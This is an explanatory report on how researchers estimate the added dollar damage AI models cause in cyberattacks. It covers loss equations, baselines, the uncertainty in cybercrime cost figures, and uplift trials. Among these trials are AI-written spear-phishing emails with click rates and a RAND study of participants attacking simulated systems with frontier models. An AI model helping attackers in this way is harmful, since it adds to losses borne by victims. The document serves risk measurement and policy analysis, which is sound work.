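# Estimating the dollar damage an AI model adds to cyberattacks

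## What does it mean for a model to add a dollar of damage?

Some laws and company policies now set limits on AI risk in dollars. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both use a figure of $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These limits cover cyberattacks among other harms, so applying them requires estimating how much a given AI model adds to the losses from cyberattacks.

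Added damage, which much of the literature calls marginal or counterfactual damage, is the loss that occurs with the model available minus the loss that would have occurred without it. Suppose criminals use an AI model to steal $3 million from a bank. If they would have stolen $2 million without the model, it added $1 million. If they would have stolen $3 million anyway, it added nothing, even if they used it at every stage.

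Only one of the two worlds ever exists. After a release, investigators can count the losses in the world with the model, though imperfectly, but they have to estimate the losses in the world without it. Before a release, when a company or regulator has to decide, both figures are forecasts. Later evidence is of limited use in correcting them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm directly attributable to AI. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, judges cybercrime records too incomplete and ambiguous to show an AI-driven rise directly. Researchers therefore model the world they can't observe by combining parts they can estimate.

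### The loss equation

The parts come from ordinary risk analysis. Murray and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, multiply the frequency of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success does. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI can raise it by two routes: it can draw more people into crime, and it can let each of them work faster. The result has four risk factors:

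expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups target one kind of business. Each group makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000 on average. Then a new AI model is released, and all four numbers rise somewhat.

- Without the model: 100 × 10 × 2% × $500,000 = $10 million a year
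- With the model: 130 × 12 × 3% × $550,000 = about $25.7 million a year

The added damage is about $15.7 million a year. The increases multiply (1.3 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1 is about 2.57), so the loss is more than two and a half times as large even though no factor grew by more than half. If each increase had happened alone, the extra attackers would have added $3 million, the extra attempts $2 million, the higher success rate $5 million and the higher loss per successful attack $1 million. These sum to $11 million. The other $4.7 million arises only because the increases happen together, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. An experiment that measured only the success rate would account for about a third of the added damage in this case.

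The improvement AI gives an attacker is called uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers can launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims). All three are easier to express as ratios than as dollars. A test might show that attackers succeed 50% more often with a model than without it, but converting that into dollars also requires an estimate of the loss without AI. If that loss were $5 million instead of $10 million, the same four ratios would yield added damage of $7.9 million, so any error in the estimated loss without AI produces a proportional error in the added damage.

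The equation's averages can also hide differences between attackers. Newcomers whom AI draws into crime are probably less skilled than the established groups, so the average success rate could fall as the number of attackers rises. Modellers therefore treat different kinds of attacker separately. Many use a scale that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2024, which ranks operations by "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5. According to the definitions reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an OC1 operation has roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. An OC3 operation, the level of well-known criminal groups, has ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which have 1,000 people, years to spend and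 up to $1 billion.

Modellers break down the chance of success in a similar way. The standard tool is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the stages of a cyberattack and the methods attackers use in each. Murray and colleagues use it to break every attack they model into steps. This is useful because small gains at each step compound. If an attack has four necessary steps and the attacker has a 38% chance of getting through each, the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 42%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A gain that would look minor in a test of any one step therefore produces the whole efficacy uplift in the example above.

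### Three baselines

The $15.7 million is the damage the new model adds relative to a world without AI. Suppose instead that attackers already have an older model, which has raised the yearly loss to $22 million. The new model then adds only $3.7 million, even though its abilities are the same. The world a model is compared with is called the baseline, and three baselines are in use.

One baseline is a world without AI. Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mostly from historical rates and case studies, and then ask what AI changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older policy that the company keeps alongside the one with the $1 billion figure, uses a similar baseline. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the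 tools of, for example, 2021. California's law has a narrower baseline of this kind. It excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

A fixed date such as 2021 is a convenient baseline, but it differs from a present without AI because cybercrime would have changed anyway as defences improved and more business moved online. If the loss in the example had been $8 million in 2021 and would have grown to $10 million without AI, comparing with 2021 would attribute to the model $2 million that it did not cause.

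A second baseline is the AI already available, which may be the company's own previous model or the best one on the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, seems to favor this baseline, since it looks for heightened risk from a model that is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is a natural comparison for a decision about one release, because criminals would still have the old model if the company withheld the new one.

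This measure doesn't show how damage accumulates over a series of releases. If four more models each add $3.7 million to the example, the yearly loss passes $40 million, four times the level without AI, even though no single release added more than the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look incrementally safe while the total becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. The measure also fails if two equally capable models come out on the same day and together raise the loss from $10 million to $25.7 million. If either were withdrawn, attackers would switch to the other, so each model adds nothing by this measure, even though the two together add $15.7 million.

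The last baseline is the AI that competitors would soon release anyway. If a competitor would release an equivalent model in six months, the new model in the example adds about $1.9 million in extra losses over those six months and nothing after that. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, mostly ones already released. That count dates from October 2025, and the policies keep changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July 2026.

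The right baseline depends on the decision. A company weighing one release can reasonably ask what that release changes. A legislature that wants to know how AI as a whole affects the cost of crime needs the comparison with no AI, and would learn very little from a list of small increments. In the example, a dollar figure without its baseline could mean $15.7 million, $3.7 million or $1.9 million. The largest is about eight times the smallest, even though all three are based on the same facts.

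### Incidents, years and averages

The limits in California's law and in OpenAI's newer policy apply to a single incident, while the loss equation gives a year's total. The total can be very large even if every incident is far below the limit. With a thousand times as many attackers as in the example, the model would add $15.7 billion a year through some 47,000 successful attacks that cost about half a million dollars each, far less than $1 billion. GovAI observes that company frameworks are usually designed around discrete, large events, while cybercrime does its harm through many scattered ones. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might cover the scattered kind, since it refers to enabling large-scale attacks, which could include AI that scales up many small ones.

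The equation also yields an expected annual loss, which can differ greatly from the loss in any actual year. It is the average over all the outcomes the risk model allows, weighted by their probability. Cyber losses tend to have a heavy tail, with a few rare events accounting for much of the total. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand costs $400 million and the rest cost $100,000 each. The average is still about $500,000, and with 20 successes a year the expected loss is still about $10 million. But in about 49 years out of 50 the large event would not happen and the loss would be about $2 million. In the remaining year it would exceed $400 million.

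With 47 successes a year, as in the case with AI, the chance of at least one large event in a given year rises from about 2% to about 4.6%. Most of the added damage comes from that increase, so most years would show none of it. The losses in a single year after a release are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the model added, whether or not a large event occurs.

Added damage also depends on whose use of the model is counted. Gross added damage counts only what attackers do with the model, while net added damage subtracts the losses that defenders prevent with it. If defenders in the example used the model to prevent $6 million of losses a year, the net figure would be $9.7 million, and if they prevented $20 million, it would be negative. GovAI acknowledges that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. Taken literally, defining added damage as the difference between a world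 with the model and one without it gives a net figure, because defenders also have the model in the first world. Studies that measure only what attackers gain from the model estimate the gross figure. A limit on damage from a single incident fits the gross figure better, because preventing a loss at one company doesn't reduce the loss at another.

### Which costs count, and who bears them

"Damage per success" depends heavily on which costs it includes, though it looks like the simplest of the four factors. The main kinds of cost fall on different people.

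| Kind of cost | What it includes | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and extortion | Stolen money or digital currency, ransoms | The victim, or its insurer |
| Response | Investigation, repair, legal fees, settlements | The victim, or its insurer |
| Interruption | Sales and output lost while systems are down | The victim, its customers and its suppliers |
| Defence spending | Staff, software and services for prevention | Every organisation that protects itself, attacked or not |
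| Indirect harm | Lost intellectual property, damaged reputation, weakened national security | The victim's owners and the public |

GovAI's estimate of global cybercrime costs includes direct losses, response costs and defence spending. It leaves out lost intellectual property, damaged reputations and wider social harm as too hard to measure, which is defensible for a baseline but lowers the total by an unknown amount. Defence spending doesn't belong in the loss equation because it isn't part of the damage from any one successful attack. But if fear of a model leads firms to buy more protection, that spending is a real cost of the model even if no attack succeeds.

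Whether the breach of the US credit firm Equifax passes the $1 billion line depends on which costs count. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the short-term costs at $221.5 million, the legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million, and court-ordered security improvements at $1 billion or more. The total is at least $1.8 billion, but without the security improvements it is about $800 million to $920 million. California's law refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", and it is far from clear that a court-ordered upgrade is either. The $1.5 billion stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 passes the line without counting any other costs.

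At the other extreme, an estimate built from ransoms alone would be far too low. The fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers $4.4 million in 2021, but Surnow stresses that victims also face disruption, legal fees and recovery costs whether or not they pay a ransom. Adding every loss together makes the estimate too high, because some losses overlap. When a company's share price falls after an attack, for instance, the fall partly reflects the repair bills and lawsuits that investors expect, so adding the lost market value to those costs counts the same money twice.

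The party that pays first often passes the cost on to customers through higher prices and to employees through layoffs. Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks to fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States, which have less money for security and may not get access to the best defensive models. A dollar total reveals little about who bears a loss or how much it harms them. A $200,000 loss can close a small business, but it would take 5,000 such losses to equal the single $1 billion incident that the law addresses.

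## How are losses from cyberattacks measured, and how good are the figures?

To estimate what losses would be without an AI model, researchers mostly start from what cyberattacks already cost. Published figures differ enormously. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, reports that the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted a cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025. GovAI estimates about $500 billion a year. If an AI model raised losses by 1%, it would add $105 billion using the first figure and about $5 billion using the second.

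The full study behind GovAI's figure explains much of the gap. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Only seven were totals that the original sources had published. The team worked out the other 20 from raw data and rough assumptions. An ideal estimate would fill in three quantities for each type of crime and add up the results:

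total loss = sum over crime types of (potential victims × share victimised per year × average loss per victim)

Census data and business registers give the number of potential victims fairly accurately. The other two quantities are much harder to measure, and each method produces different errors.

### Police complaints and criminals' income

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center keeps the best-known record of complaints. In 2024 it received nearly 860,000 complaints and recorded losses of $16.6 billion. About 256,000 of the complaints involved a loss of money, with an average loss of about $65,000. The $16.6 billion covers mostly US victims and mostly money that went straight to criminals. It excludes the cost of repairs and may include money that victims later got back. An FBI team freezes or recovers about 70% of the funds in some cases of payment fraud within the United States.

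Most victims never file a complaint. The center's head said that only 10% to 12% of US victims did so in 2016, and the UK's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at about 14%. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate world losses at about $630 billion by multiplying the $16.6 billion by 10, to account for unreported losses, and by 3.8, the ratio of world to US economic output. If victims reported 90% of losses, the same method would give $70 billion.

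Multiplying by 10 also assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. This is doubtful, because people with larger losses have a stronger reason to report them. If unreported losses averaged a tenth of the size of reported ones, the multiplier would fall from 10 to 1.9 and the world total to about $120 billion.

Other researchers estimate losses from what criminals earn. They trace payments into cryptocurrency wallets that belong to known criminals, or multiply the number of workers in scam centres by what each one brings in. Wallet tracing misses every payment in ordinary money. The scam-centre method requires a figure for earnings per worker, which nobody outside the business knows. GovAI's team got $111 billion to $300 billion a year using the monthly quotas that escaped workers describe, but $0.7 billion to $35 billion using the ransoms that scam bosses charge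 to release a worker.

### Why one answer can move a national total

Victim surveys avoid the problem of unreported crime because researchers question a random sample of people or firms, including victims who never called the police. This works well for things spread fairly evenly across a population, such as voting intentions, but cybercrime losses are very uneven. Most people lose nothing in a given year, most victims lose little, and a few lose a great deal. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, argue that a sample can therefore represent the population well but still give a very poor estimate of its losses.

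Even a random survey in which everyone tells the truth can badly misestimate losses from online crime when a few victims account for much of the total. Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, 2% lose $200 each per year, or $0.8 billion in total, and one in 10,000 loses $50,000, which adds $1 billion. The true total is $1.8 billion. A researcher who surveys 1,000 adults has to multiply every reported dollar by 200,000 to get a national figure. About nine times in ten, the sample contains nobody with a large loss, and the estimate is about $0.8 billion, less than half the true total. In most of the remaining cases, it contains one such person, who alone adds $10 billion, and the estimate is about $10.8 billion, six times the true total.

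If someone types $50,000 instead of $500, the estimate rises by almost the same $10 billion. Such mistakes and lies don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no upper limit on exaggeration. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded the answers of two respondents out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. The commission's totals were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley conclude that either identity theft fell steeply just before the middle survey or all three figures are extremely noisy.

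Survey estimates of losses depend on the few respondents who were victims. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 victims. If their losses are as concentrated as wealth is in the United States, one of the 20 accounts for about half of the estimate. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer questions about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey overstates their number about fivefold.

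Florêncio and Herley suggest checking how concentrated losses are by dividing the average loss by the median, the loss of the victim in the middle of the ranking. For US household wealth, the ratio is about 4. In one set of FBI complaints, the average loss was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of almost 10. They calculate that at that ratio, the top 1% of victims would typically account for 78% of the losses. They would discard any estimate that doesn't disclose how concentrated the losses are.

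They conclude that the surveys of the 2000s deserve no faith at all. That seems fair for samples of a few thousand people that include a few dozen victims, but larger samples make the estimates more reliable. With 10,000 respondents in the invented country, each reported dollar would add $20,000 to the estimate, and about nine times in ten the estimate would fall between roughly $0.8 billion and $2.8 billion.

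### GovAI's $500 billion

GovAI's total combines two surveys with figures for spending on security. The business part comes from the UK government's 2025 survey of 2,180 firms, in which 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered real harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and they reported an average cost of £8,260 for their worst incident. Spread over all firms, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to include the year's other incidents, by the 1.4 million UK businesses with employees, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

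The factor of 3 is a guess, as they acknowledge, and the result depends heavily on it. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the world total would be about $60 billion. Firms that reported a breach or attack had about 20 a year on average. If each cost as much as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The authors expect the true total to be nearer the low end, because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a year's loss.

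Florêncio and Herley's objection applies here too. If the sample matches the survey's percentages, only about 150 firms had harm to report. Fewer than 80 of the firms with cost data had 250 or more employees. Some British companies have over 100,000, so the average could depend on whether one of those companies was in the sample. The survey's publishers warn against extrapolating its cost figures.

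For individuals, GovAI uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles. Herley also co-wrote the critique, and this survey is much better than the ones he criticized, with a larger sample and plain descriptions of each crime. The six crimes it covers cost an average of $49 per adult per year. GovAI adjusts this for inflation, divides by 30% because the six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals, and scales the result to the US population and then to the world economy. This gives about $200 billion.

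Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49, and only about 1.1% of respondents, a little over 100 people, lost money to it. By GovAI's arithmetic, one more respondent with a $50,000 loss would raise the world total by about $21 billion. The 30% share used in the study's formula is also uncertain, because the study's table of inputs lists it as 14% for 2024. Dividing by 14% instead would raise the estimate for individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion.

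The last part is spending on defence. Three market research firms put worldwide security spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. GovAI uses $200 billion and assumes that half pays for prevention and the other half for responding to incidents, which the business figure already includes.

The three parts sum to about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval seems to be a judgement, since no sampling formula could capture guesses like the 3. It is still a real improvement on a range from tens of billions to tens of trillions, and it makes the $10.5 trillion figure, roughly a tenth of world economic output, look very implausible.

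Widely accepted estimates may also severely understate the true losses, according to Thomas, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This view has some support, because losses are heavy-tailed and most samples miss the largest victims, and because GovAI omits indirect harm.

The $500 billion total is too broad a baseline for cyberattacks because it includes the $100 billion spent on prevention and about $200 billion in losses to individuals, much of it from fraud in which nobody breaks into a computer. The business part, about $200 billion, is a closer match. An extra $1 billion a year would raise the business part by 0.5% and the full total by 0.2%, and either increase is far too small for surveys or complaint records to detect.

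### Insurance claims, company accounts and share prices

Records of individual attacks, such as insurance claims, avoid extrapolation. Insurers check a loss before they pay, so their claims data are more reliable than survey answers. But a claim records what the insurer paid, which can be much less than the victim lost. If an attack costs a company $12 million and its policy pays up to $5 million after the first $1 million, the recorded figure is $5 million. The data also omit uninsured firms and losses that policies exclude. They took a long time to build up. According to Florêncio and Herley, a vice-president of the insurer Chubb said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data".

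Company accounts and public filings cover costs that insurance doesn't, including lost sales. They are most useful for large attacks on listed companies, because small firms rarely publish anything and large firms don't itemise small losses. A database of published losses therefore describes unusually bad attacks, and treating them as typical produces absurdly high totals. In 2018 RAND took about 900 such attacks, calculated the fraction of revenue each victim had lost, and applied those fractions to whole sectors of the economy. This gave an estimated loss of $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world output.

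Two other RAND models gave $799 billion and $10.1 trillion. They added up what attackers could destroy or steal, without estimating how often attackers succeed. The $10.1 trillion model treated every asset as exposed, including cornfields. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, RAND never meant these numbers as estimates of actual losses.

Economists can use share prices to estimate costs that don't appear on invoices, such as a damaged reputation. They compare a company's share price after it discloses an attack with the price they would have expected from the rest of the market. If a company worth $10 billion falls 3% while similar companies fall 1%, the unexplained 2% is worth $200 million. But a single share often moves 2% for no clear reason, so the method works better for the average of many attacks than for one attack. It also measures what investors expect to lose, and they may be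 wrong. Surnow finds that small attacks cause only slight, brief falls, while major ones can depress a price for a long time.

### FAIR and insurers' catastrophe models

These records describe past losses. To estimate what they could lose next year, many companies use a method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which applies the loss equation to a single organisation. The first three factors together give the frequency of losses, and damage per success gives their magnitude. The magnitude includes primary losses, such as repairs and lost output, and secondary losses, such as fines and lawsuits, which follow only some attacks.

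Suppose a hospital expects four serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. That is 0.2 successful attacks a year, or an average of one every five years. Each successful attack costs $1 million in repairs and lost work, and one in four leads to another $4 million in fines and lawsuits, so the average cost is $2 million. The expected annual loss is $400,000. In practice, analysts enter a range for each quantity and run thousands of simulations to estimate the chance of a very bad year as well as the average loss.

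FAIR makes assumptions visible, but its estimates are only as good as the numbers people put into them. They also usually count only the organisation's own losses. If an attack on the hospital closes a nearby clinic, the clinic's losses appear in the estimate only if the clinic sues.

A single event can hit thousands of an insurer's customers at once, for instance through software they all use. Insurers estimate this risk with catastrophe models, which they first developed for hurricanes and earthquakes. Modellers list many possible events, give each a yearly probability, and calculate which customers it would hit and how much they would lose. Then they simulate thousands of years. The main output is an exceedance probability, the chance that losses pass a given amount within a given period. If losses pass $10 billion in 200 out of 10,000 simulated years, the exceedance probability for $10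 billion is 2% a year.

That is closer than any yearly average to what a dollar limit on a single incident requires. But the probability of the rare events is hard to estimate. Hurricane modellers can draw on more than a century of storms, whereas there have been very few very large cyberattacks. If one attack of about $10 billion has occurred since 1998, the true yearly chance of such an attack could plausibly be anything from about 0.1% to about 20%.

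### One worm, several prices

Even the cost of past catastrophes is uncertain. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya disabled hundreds of thousands of computers. Both were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. North Korea released WannaCry, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine but hit companies around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. Both figures are rounded judgements based on estimates that vary widely.

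| Attack | Basis of the estimate | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Costs that eight companies reported | $1.8 billion |
| NotPetya | Ukrainian minister's figure, scaled to other countries | $2.6 billion |
| NotPetya | The eight companies plus their customers | $9.1 billion |
| NotPetya | Statement by a former White House adviser | At least $10 billion |
| NotPetya | The eight companies and customers, adjusted for Ukraine | About $17 billion |
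| WannaCry | Hospital costs in England, scaled to the world | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry | NotPetya's cost per infected machine | At most about $4 billion |
| WannaCry | The insurance firm Cyence, as others quote it | $4 billion or $8 billion |
| WannaCry | Share of the English health budget, applied to the world economy | $4.4 billion to $68 billion |

The most careful of these is a 2023 supply-chain study of NotPetya by Crosignani and colleagues. They found eight companies outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, that had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. They then identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies and compared each one with firms that had no such link, matched by industry, country and size.

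Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. For example, if profits relative to assets fell by 2 percentage points at the customers and by 0.7 points at the comparison firms, the remaining 1.3 points would be the effect of the attack. The actual estimate for customers was 1.3 points, which the study conservatively converts into $7.3 billion of lost profit. It found no significant effect on suppliers. About 80% of the $9.1 billion was lost by the victims' customers, and a count of the victims' own costs would not include it.

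Halstead and Righetti explain that the figure could be too high because the comparison firms are in the same industry, so some of them probably gained business that the affected customers lost. If one firm loses $1 million in profit and its rival gains $1 million, the economy has lost nothing, but the gap between them is $2 million. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. The German company Beiersdorf, for example, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

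The figure could also be too low, because the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian firms, and Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. Adjusting for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion. The lower estimate of $2.6 billion starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its output, or about $1,100 per infected computer. It then assumes higher costs per computer in richer countries. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article that quoted the minister. GovAI reasonably gives more weight to the supply-chain study, but $10 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

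There is less evidence on WannaCry. One study put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics in England at about £6 million, while the UK health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Scaling either figure to the whole world requires assuming that other organisations suffered in proportion, and nobody knows whether they did. Halstead and Righetti consider a worldwide loss of $1 billion to $4 billion credible, though they could not find Cyence's calculations.

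Older figures are less reliable. A widely used list of major attacks puts the SoBig worm of 2003 at $65 billion and the MyDoom worm of 2004 at $67 billion, several times the cost of NotPetya. At a 2003 hearing in the US Congress, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest numbers came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and stood to gain from publicity. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of US organisations found 1.6-fold growth. If damage had grown at the survey's rate, the cost in 2003 would have been about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti suspect that the figures from before 2005 are too high by a factor of ten or more. Anyone who fits a catastrophe model to the list of major attacks will greatly overstate the chance of a huge loss.

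### The Jaguar Land Rover attack

The loss estimate for a more recent attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, has a published range and a known list of the costs it includes. The attack forced the company to halt production for five weeks from 1 September 2025. On 22 October the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Computer Weekly gives the centre's modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

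The centre builds a financial model of each event from press reports, partners' data and advice from incident response specialists. Reviewers test the model and a technical committee makes the final decision, as Computer Weekly described when the centre set out its plans. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the model uses six measures, including lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain losses. The centre then ranks the event on a five-point scale by its cost and the number of people affected, and it rated the Jaguar Land Rover attack a 3.

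The range is narrow, about 15% either side of its midpoint, but it covers only the uncertainty inside the model. The centre published it while the factories were still returning to normal, and warned in a statement quoted by teiss that the cost could be higher if recovery took longer than expected or if the attack had seriously affected the systems that run the factories. The British plants normally build about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so the halt delayed or cancelled some 25,000 cars over five working weeks. If the company later made up some of that output, part of the loss was only a delay, as with Beiersdorf's sales, and the cost could turn out lower.

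The centre also deliberately leaves out some costs. Assured (2025) lists these as liability, fines, apology payments and effects on individuals, which are often unknown soon after an attack. The centre regards many of them as transfers between parties, which makes sense for a fine but not for an injury. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) says that criminals now commonly disrupt key services, including hospitals, and that some of this disruption leads to deaths. Although the centre's method works well for an attack on a car factory, it would miss these deaths because it excludes effects on individuals.

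Analysts predict that Jaguar Land Rover itself will bear more than half of the cost, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. Even at the bottom of the range, the company's share alone would be more than $1 billion, the limit in California's law. But much of the cost is lost production, which, like Equifax's court-ordered upgrades, may not count as property damage under that law. If it doesn't, the attack might fall below the limit.

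## What do controlled experiments show about how much AI helps attackers?

Loss figures provide a baseline, but they don't measure how much an AI model would change it. To measure that, researchers run uplift trials. They randomly assign people to attempt hacking exercises with or without an AI model, then compare how many succeed and how long they take. If people chose for themselves, skilled hackers might be more likely to use AI, and AI users would then do better even if the model were useless. Random assignment spreads skill evenly across the two groups, apart from chance differences.

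### What a small trial can detect

In small groups, luck alone can produce large differences. Suppose 30 people attempt an exercise with AI and 30 attempt it without. With AI 12 succeed, and without it 6 do, so the success rates are 40% and 20% and the difference is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by luck, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 points

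The 95% interval (the result ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the trial is consistent with anything from AI slightly hindering people to AI tripling their success rate.

The loss equation uses the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. Here the ratio is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.6 because both rates are uncertain. If the yearly loss without AI is $10 million, as in the first section's example, and nothing else changes, the best estimate of the added damage is $10 million a year, with an interval from a saving of about $1.4 million to an addition of about $36 million.

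A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 30 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 80 people per group, or about 135 under the stricter significance standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for novel claims. If a small trial finds no significant effect, that is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

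Real attacks succeed much less often than attacks in exercises, and rare successes are harder to study. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the gain in the first section's example, would take about 3,800 people per group. Testing one step of the attack at a time would not be much easier, since detecting a rise from 38% to 42% would take about 2,400 people per group.

Even a large trial can underestimate how much a model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the control group may use AI without permission, which narrows the gap between the groups. If a quarter of the control group did so in the example, its expected success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.

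### The first trials

*CyberSecEval 3* (2024) describes an early study in which Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person attempted one exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither half did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice on the first exercise could have made it look more helpful than it was. But with about 31 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

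Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password, is easier to test because each recipient either clicks or doesn't. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for emails by AI with some human help.

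With roughly 25 people per group, the gap between the AI emails and the generic ones is too large to be due to chance. The tie between the AI emails and the expert ones is much less certain, because the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction. How much AI helps a criminal also depends on what the criminal would have done without it. AI multiplied the click rate by 4.5 for a criminal who would otherwise have sent generic emails, but didn't change it for one who would have paid an expert.

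The second kind of criminal would gain mainly from lower costs. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when attackers target large audiences. That figure comes from an economic model, since nobody in the experiment lost money. A click is only an early step in a theft, so a click rate 4.5 times as high doesn't imply losses 4.5 times as high.

### RAND's trial of 157 people

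RAND ran a larger trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half of them had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each simulating an attack from beginning to end.

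On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, the 95% interval for the 18-point increase would run from slightly below zero to about 38 points. The result is consistent with AI helping beginners most, but it is too imprecise to confirm that.

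Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. When nearly everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that helps a little. A biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had the same problem. Its 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, and 5.2% of those with AI finished (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

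Among participants who completed a challenge, Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. Because these comparisons leave out people who didn't finish, the groups with and without AI may differ despite random assignment. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would make the measured speed-up too small.

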